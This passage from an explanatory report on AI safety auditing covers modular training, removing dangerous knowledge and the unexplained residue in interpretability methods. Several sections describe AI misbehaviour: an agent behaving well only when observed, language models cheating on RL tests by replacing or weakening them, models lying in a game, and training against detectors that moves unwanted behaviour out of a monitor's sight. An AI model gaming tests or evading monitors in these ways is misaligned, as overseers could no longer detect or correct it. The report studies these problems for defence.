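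How much this matters depends on who has the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can refuse requests to fine-tune on virology, but it also has to protect the switches that turn the module on, since anyone who could use them would have the complete capability. A company that publishes the weights can delete the module first, but it can't control what anyone trains the model on afterwards.

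#### Loss is not danger

All these comparisons of removed knowledge measure how well a model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues did not test dangerous abilities directly because their models were too small to give meaningful results. They checked that deletion had raised the loss across many biology tokens, rather than making a few tokens extremely hard to predict. Even so, an average over a whole domain is weak evidence about any particular dangerous step, because a model could predict most virology papers poorly and still retain the one technique that an attacker lacks.

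For a frontier model, the developer should therefore repeat the usual tests for dangerous capabilities with the module off, including having experts try to get the model's help with realistic tasks. If the model still does well on these tests, the decomposition has failed at its main purpose, even if the model's loss is high.

#### Later training could undo the separation

Nobody has yet reported what happens when a GRAM model goes through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues say that such training could strengthen or weaken the separation. If the examples included answers about viruses and the shared weights learned from them, some of the removed knowledge could return. The developer could keep routing labelled examples to the modules, but would have to label conversations as well as documents. Conversations about legitimate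 medicine could be especially hard to label.

#### Users can supply the knowledge

A model can still use information in its context after a module is deleted. A user could paste virology papers into the prompt, or an agent with internet access could look them up, and the model could then reason about their contents. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is, and see SGTM as one layer of protection among several.

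A reader of Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could learn continually or work out missing knowledge. Another commenter replied that it would, because an attacker would have to supply a huge amount of material, which takes more computation, and the company running the model could watch for it. This seems right for models behind a company's own interface. The argument is weaker for published weights, because nobody monitors those prompts, and it also weakens as models need less material to work out the rest.

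#### The model can infer what it never read

After a deletion, the model may still be able to reconstruct some of the removed knowledge from what remains. The best direct evidence comes from *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), which trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and made each article removable. In every layer, 500 neurons were always on, and each article also used its own fixed, random set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. This required knowing only which article a text came from, not its subject.

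The researchers removed an article by switching off its 100 neurons and using those of the most similar article instead. The model lost most of the facts found only in the removed article and kept those that other articles shared. But it could still predict some facts that had appeared nowhere else. A model retrained from scratch without the article could predict them too, which means that they could be inferred from the rest of the training data. Similarly, a model could still predict a dangerous paper's conclusions after the paper was completely removed, if those conclusions followed from harmless papers.

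The 6 million articles share the pool of neurons, and each neuron is used for about 75,000 of them on average. The article's neurons are therefore also not a module in the usual sense. An auditor could use this method to remove a source, but not to find one small part of the model that handles a subject.

Anthropic considers entanglement a deeper problem for both filtering and GRAM, because some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate cleanly from general knowledge. Vaccine designers and weapon designers need to understand many of the same things about viruses. Putting all of that knowledge in the module makes the model less useful to doctors once the module is deleted, but putting only the most dangerous parts there leaves the model with much of what it would need to work them out.

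### Removing a disposition instead of a subject

Documents that teach a model to deceive are much harder to label than documents about virology. Researchers produced emergent misalignment by training on insecure code, which shows that a document's subject can be a misleading guide to what a model learns from it. Methods such as EMO avoid the labelling by letting groups of experts form without subject labels, but they give the developer no direct way to choose deception as one of the groups.

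A developer can instead label what the model does during training. Cloud and colleagues tried an early version of this in a simple grid world, where an agent could go to a diamond or a ghost and the researchers wanted it to choose the diamond. They could see the outcome in only some trials. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid the ghost when they could see the outcome and to accept it when they couldn't. Gradient routing put the two behaviours in separate modules, so the researchers could use the diamond module alone. This worked to some extent even when they could see only 1% of the outcomes.

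Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, extended the idea to language models that cheat to get a high score. In their main experiment, a model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return its answer with code to test it. It could cheat by replacing the test, weakening it or substituting an easier puzzle, but a monitor could detect only replaced tests. When the researchers penalised the flagged answers, the model stopped replacing tests and learned to weaken them instead. When they sent the flagged answers to a removable module and deleted that module after training, cheating of every kind nearly disappeared.

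This result is promising for auditors because the method worked even when the monitor missed whole types of cheating. The reward did not depend on the monitor, so the model gained nothing by learning to evade it. But the researchers also trained the rest of the model on separate programming tasks where it could not cheat. A developer who wanted to remove deceptiveness would need similar tasks in which deception is impossible, and realistic ones are hard to design.

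The developer would also need a monitor that recognised some real deception, and existing lie detectors can fail on whole categories of lies. Absorption might extend from the lies a detector catches to those it misses, as it seems to have done with cheating, but only if the model produces both kinds in much the same way. Deception may instead involve several different mechanisms.

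## Accounting for what does not separate

Every method so far leaves part of the model outside its modules. GRAM's modules share one large core, EMO's groups of experts share the attention heads, and VPD's pieces add up to the full model only when a leftover part is included. The residue of a decomposition is the portion of the model's computation that it leaves unexplained or that all its parts share. An auditor should expect a large model to have a few real modules and a large residue.

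### How modular a large model is

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) is the most direct test on a large model. They studied Command A+, Cohere's open model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. They used the router's choices to pick six families of 16 experts, one each for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and fixed their predictions before ablating anything. A family counted as a module if ablating it hurt performance on its own subject more than ablating 16 random experts did, and if the harm to each related subject was at most a third of the harm to its own.

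Only the Arabic family passed on fresh text after sampling error was taken into account. Ablating it raised the prediction error on Arabic by 1.80, making the model about six times as uncertain about each next token. The limit for random experts was 0.64. Even this module is not cleanly separate, since ablating it also raised the error on English by 0.43 (about 50% more uncertainty), although ablating any 16 experts might cause some of that increase. The test compared Arabic only with other languages, so it does not show how the ablation affected mathematics or code.

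An auditor could have judged the other families separate or not, depending on the measure. Ablating the code experts changed no scores on 60 programming problems but made the model much worse at predicting the text of such problems. The mathematics family looked separate when Salomone and colleagues measured the likelihood of correct solutions. When they used tests instead, ablating it lowered scores by 16 points in mathematics and 11 on a general exam, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions.

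Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates because it has its own script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics and code share reasoning machinery. They did not test any safety-related abilities. If their explanation is right, the ability to plan an attack is more likely to resemble mathematics than Arabic, and much of it would fall in the residue.

### Leftover weights

VPD's leftover, $\Delta$, is the difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its pieces. The method treats $\Delta$ as unneeded on every input by definition, so the auditor has to check that it does nothing. The obvious check is to delete it. When Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues did so and kept all the pieces, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.72. The original model had reached 2.72 after 82% of its training, so by this measure deleting $\Delta$ undid the last 18%. With only the pieces marked as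 needed, the error was between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8 to 12% of its training.

The adversarial search described earlier is a harsher test. It reached a KL divergence as high as 40, more than half the 67 produced by setting every weight matrix to zero.

Bushnaq and colleagues left the embedding matrix out of the decomposition. This matrix turns tokens into vectors and, at the end, vectors into scores for tokens. It holds about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters. It is easier to interpret than the other weights because each row belongs to one token, and it would be a much smaller fraction of a large model. Even so, a reader of a safety case should know which weights were decomposed.

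A small reconstruction error doesn't prove that the residue is harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues show why with a deliberately useless decomposition. It has one piece for each training text, invented to produce the right output for that text and marked as needed only there. A last piece, marked as never needed, contains the difference between the real weights and the sum of the invented pieces. The decomposition reproduces the model's output perfectly on every training text, but the model's actual mechanisms are all in the last piece, which an auditor would ignore. Requiring the output to stay the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is deleted rules this out.

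It is uncertain whether larger models can meet that requirement. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tried versions of VPD on Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, which have about 2 and 8 billion parameters. Dropping two of VPD's training goals, including the one about deletions, made the pieces easier to interpret but less useful for editing the weights. The study leaves open whether any method can produce pieces that people can edit independently and in any combination.

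### The general core

In GRAM, the core is everything outside the modules. Each module in Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model has 49 million parameters, so with one module on, more than nine tenths of the weights in use are in the core. The dangerous-capability tests recommended earlier measure what this core can do, because they are run with all the modules off.

An ordinary mixture of experts has a core that nobody designated, and the auditor has to find it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that serve every subject. In three models, they ranked the experts by the average weight the router gave them on questions from each of nine subjects. They then compared the top experts $A$ and $B$ for each pair of subjects by their overlap,

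$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The average overlap score between subjects' top experts was about 0.87 in all three models. For OLMoE, which uses eight experts per token, this means two subjects typically shared about seven and a half of their top eight. One of the models already had two experts that were always on, but a shared group still formed among its other experts.

These figures may overstate the core. Wang, Xu and colleagues normally recorded the router's choices only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way whatever their subject. Salomone and colleagues found routing much more spread out in Command A+, with half of the experts handling about 62% of it. When they switched off up to 32 of the most widely shared experts, the score on a general exam fell by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse.

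Even when every subject uses an expert, some subjects may not need it. An auditor should therefore measure both use, through overlap, and need, through ablation. Such redundancy makes auditing harder, because a core with spare capacity may take over the work of a deleted module.

### Inputs that the explanation does not cover

An explanation can also work for most inputs and fail on the rest. The best-known coverage figure for a commercial model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Lindsey and colleagues built a readable substitute, with 30 million features, for the MLPs of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced which features led to each answer. Where the substitute differed from the real model, they added uninterpretable "error nodes" to make up the difference. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried,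 and even in those cases, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They also took the model's attention patterns as given instead of explaining them.

The failures are not random, and they include the kind of prompt that attackers write on purpose. One of the prompts asked for a program to search for passwords, with the request misspelled and in scrambled capitals. The model refused, but error nodes accounted for almost everything on the scrambled words, so it was impossible to trace where the refusal came from.

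For sparse autoencoders, the usual measure is the unexplained share of the model's internal activity. If $x$ is the activity at a token, $\hat{x}$ the autoencoder's reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the average activity, it is

$$U = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}.$$

Larger autoencoders lower $U$, but perhaps not to zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the error in three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A linear formula applied to the original activity could predict about half of the error, and some of that half seems to consist of features that a larger autoencoder would learn. In the middle layers, the other half stayed about the same size however large the autoencoder was, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. This half also damaged the model's predictions in proportion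 to its size.

Engels and colleagues found that large autoencoders mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. So an auditor who repeats an analysis with a larger autoencoder does not get an independent check on the tokens where the smaller one failed.

A low $U$ can also mislead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept key parts of some autoencoders fixed at random values. These autoencoders still reconstructed the activity well, and their features scored about as well for interpretability as those of fully trained ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly objects that a natural language autoencoder's description can contain enough information to rebuild the activity and still be wrong about what the activity does.

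### What an average hides

Suppose that the auditor of the invented 20-component model can explain its output on 99.9% of inputs. That still leaves 1,000 unexamined in every million. Suppose also that the explanation's error is 0.001 on the inputs it covers and 5 on the others, where it is useless. The average error is

$$0.999\times 0.001 + 0.001\times 5 \approx 0.006,$$

and anyone who saw only this number would think the explanation nearly perfect.

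If 10 inputs in a million are attempts at misuse, all ten could be among the 1,000. In general, if a share $q$ of inputs is unexplained and a share $p$ is dangerous, the unexplained share of the dangerous inputs can be as high as

$$\min\!\left(\frac{q}{p},\,1\right).$$

Here $q/p$ is 100, so 99.9% coverage guarantees nothing about misuse. Overall coverage would have to be 99.9999% ($q$ of one in a million) to guarantee that the explanation covers at least 90% of misuse attempts.

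Measuring coverage directly on dangerous inputs is much easier. The auditor could check a random sample of 300 misuse attempts. If the explanation covered all of them, the auditor could be 95% confident that it would fail on less than about 1% of such attempts. This test would not measure coverage of new kinds of attack, but it would be far more informative than an average over ordinary requests, such as those for recipes and homework help.

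### Why residue hurts absence claims most

A claim about what a part does, such as that component 3 translates French, can hold even if a fifth of the model is unexplained, but a claim that the model lacks something also covers that fifth.

The earlier formula for a clean search shows how much this matters. Suppose the invented model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous mechanism, and the auditor would always recognise the mechanism in the explained share and never outside it. If a quarter of such mechanisms would fall in the explained share, a clean audit lowers the probability from 10% to 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly wrote of their own method that a failure to find problems would give a safety case only "a very modest update". If 99.9% of them would fall in the explained share, the probability falls to about 0.01%, but the auditor could use that figure only after showing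 that dangerous mechanisms are as easy to explain as ordinary ones.

There is evidence that automatically generated feature labels may not be reliable. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) used a game in which language models lied to win, and checked features that an automatic method had labelled with phrases such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most of these features stayed inactive in most of the examples, although the transcripts contained obvious lies. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. An auditor who relied on the labels would have concluded that the models were not deceiving anyone.

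According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no general theorem shows that a method recovers all of a model's features. An auditor who fails to find a feature may have looked in the wrong layer, or used the wrong data or too small an autoencoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) states that no current interpretability method gives a certified, complete account of a model's computation.

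### Whether training moves computation into the residue

So far the residue has been whatever a method happens to miss, but it could become more dangerous if developers train models against their own audit tools. Suppose some unwanted behaviour earns reward, and the developer adds a penalty whenever a detector finds signs of it in the explained part of the model. Training can avoid the penalty by removing the behaviour or by moving it into computation the detector doesn't read. It favours whichever change is easier to reach, so the behaviour could end up in the residue even if the model has no intention to hide it.

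Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two routes mathematically. Let $z$ be the detector's score, $\rho(z)$ the penalty and $\pi$ the probability that the model gives to its own output. In simplified form, the gradient of the average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\rho(z)\,\nabla\log\pi\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\rho'(z)\,\nabla z\bigr].$$

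The left term changes what the model does, while the right term changes how the detector responds to the same output. A developer can block the right term, but the model's internal activity will still shift somewhat as it learns.

In their experiments, on models with up to 32 billion parameters, this kind of training substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour. It also changed the internal signal. Sometimes the signal moved to a new direction, where the old detector missed it but a refitted one found it. In other cases it vanished from the layer or survived in a nonlinear form that a simple detector can't read. Refitted linear detectors recovered the signal in most settings. The original detector stayed largely reliable when the researchers blocked the right term, but deteriorated substantially when they did not.

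Studies of other signals have found similar results. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites earlier work in which training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning could preserve bad behaviour while making it harder to detect. The BLOCK-EM experiment is also consistent with this, since the suppressed misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers.

The argument is therefore sound as a description of what training can do, but the evidence comes from single detectors, selected features and written reasoning. None of these experiments penalised parts of a full decomposition and then checked whether the behaviour had moved into the leftover weights. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that other forms of evasion may appear in larger models. Until someone runs the test on a full decomposition, developers can take two simple precautions: keep some audit tools out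 of training altogether, and refit the others after training instead of reusing the old versions.

Keeping the tools out of the gradient doesn't remove the pressure entirely. If a developer audits a model, retrains it whenever the audit finds a problem and releases the first version that passes, any problem left in that version is one the audit could not detect.

### Separation lost in later training

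Fine-tuning could undo modularity even when no detector is involved. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning reward good answers, and unless the developer adds another objective, they don't reward keeping the model's parts separate. If changing the shared core is the easier way to improve an answer, training will change the core.

Some evidence suggests that later training needs to change the shared layers. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) trained experts for different skills separately and then combined them. Earlier projects had frozen all the shared layers while training experts, which worked for pretraining but not for later training. Reinforcement learning required unfreezing much more of the shared layers, particularly the attention heads. An expert for using software tools scored 19.6 before any training on tools, 20.3 after training with the layers that read and write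 tokens frozen, and 46.4 after training with them unfrozen. The developers then averaged the different versions of the shared layers, so an auditor who had tested each expert with its own version would have tested combinations that the final model doesn't contain.

The neurons that Zhou and colleagues linked to ordinary subjects kept almost the same ranking throughout the training that turned a model into an assistant. This suggests that knowledge stayed in the same place, but it doesn't show that the core learned nothing new. Nobody has yet reported such a test for EMO or GRAM.

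Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a way to look. Since VPD's pieces are directions in the space of weights, an auditor can express the change from fine-tuning in terms of them:

$$W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}} = \sum_c a_c\,u_c v_c^\top + R.$$

The numbers $a_c$ show which existing pieces became stronger or weaker, and $R$ is the part of the change that no combination of those pieces can express. A large $R$ would mean that fine-tuning had added something the old audit did not describe. A small $R$ would be only limited evidence of safety, because strengthening two familiar pieces can create a new interaction between them. After any substantial fine-tuning, the auditor should also repeat the ablations that first showed the pieces to be separate.

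### What partial modularity is good for

An incomplete decomposition is still useful for work that doesn't require completeness, such as explaining a known incident, where the auditor only has to find a cause and confirm it by intervening. The two best-known industrial interpretability teams have moved towards such work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year, away from decomposing whole models and towards monitoring them and finding the causes of misbehaviour. Neither team has shown that full decomposition is impossible, but an auditor shouldn't plan on having one soon.

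Partial modularity can also help an auditor rank risks, if the auditor knows which subjects separated and which did not. If deleting component 7 of the invented model removes most of its skill with pathogens, and the core alone does badly on the same tests, the auditor can spend fewer hours on pathogens and more on subjects that did not separate.

Even a weak method can be worth having as one layer of defence because, as Nanda argued, it may make different mistakes from ordinary testing. If testing misses 20 of every 100 serious problems and looking inside the model catches a quarter of those 20, the number missed falls to 15.

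A developer could use the residue as an alarm by measuring how badly an autoencoder reconstructs each input and sending the worst cases for review. In the hypothetical example, this would flag 1,000 inputs per million. At most ten would be misuse, so at least 99% of the alarms would be false. That many false alarms would be acceptable for triggering a quick automatic check, but not for blocking users.

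### Reporting residue in a safety case

The rule should be to assume that the residue can do the harm in question until tests of the residue itself show otherwise. The developer then has to report more than one average. For the claim that the invented model can't help to make a pathogen once component 7 is gone, the report might contain these entries, all of them made up:

| What the developer reports | Invented model |
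|---|---|
| Weights that belong to no component | 2% of the total; deleting them changes 1 answer in 200 about pathogens |
| Dangerous tasks completed by the whole model | 40% |
| Dangerous tasks completed without component 7 | 12% |
| Ordinary inputs that the explanation fails to cover | 0.1% |
| Known misuse attempts that it fails to cover | 15 of 300, or 5% |
| Hardest search for exceptions | 320 steps of adversarial ablation; the explanation failed after 160 |
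| Training since the decomposition | Instruction tuning; ablation tests not repeated |
| Audit tools used in training | One of four |

The developer should fix the threshold for calling an input "explained" before seeing the results, because a looser threshold makes every coverage figure look better. The figures should also describe the version users will receive, which in this example means repeating the ablation tests.

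These entries would support the claim that component 7 holds much of the model's ability with pathogens, but not the absence claim, because the model still completes 12% of the dangerous tasks without that component. The developer would have to reduce that figure, or argue that filters, monitoring and limits on access make the remaining ability safe enough. Even if the figure were zero, the 5% of misuse attempts that nobody can explain would be a reason to keep those protections.
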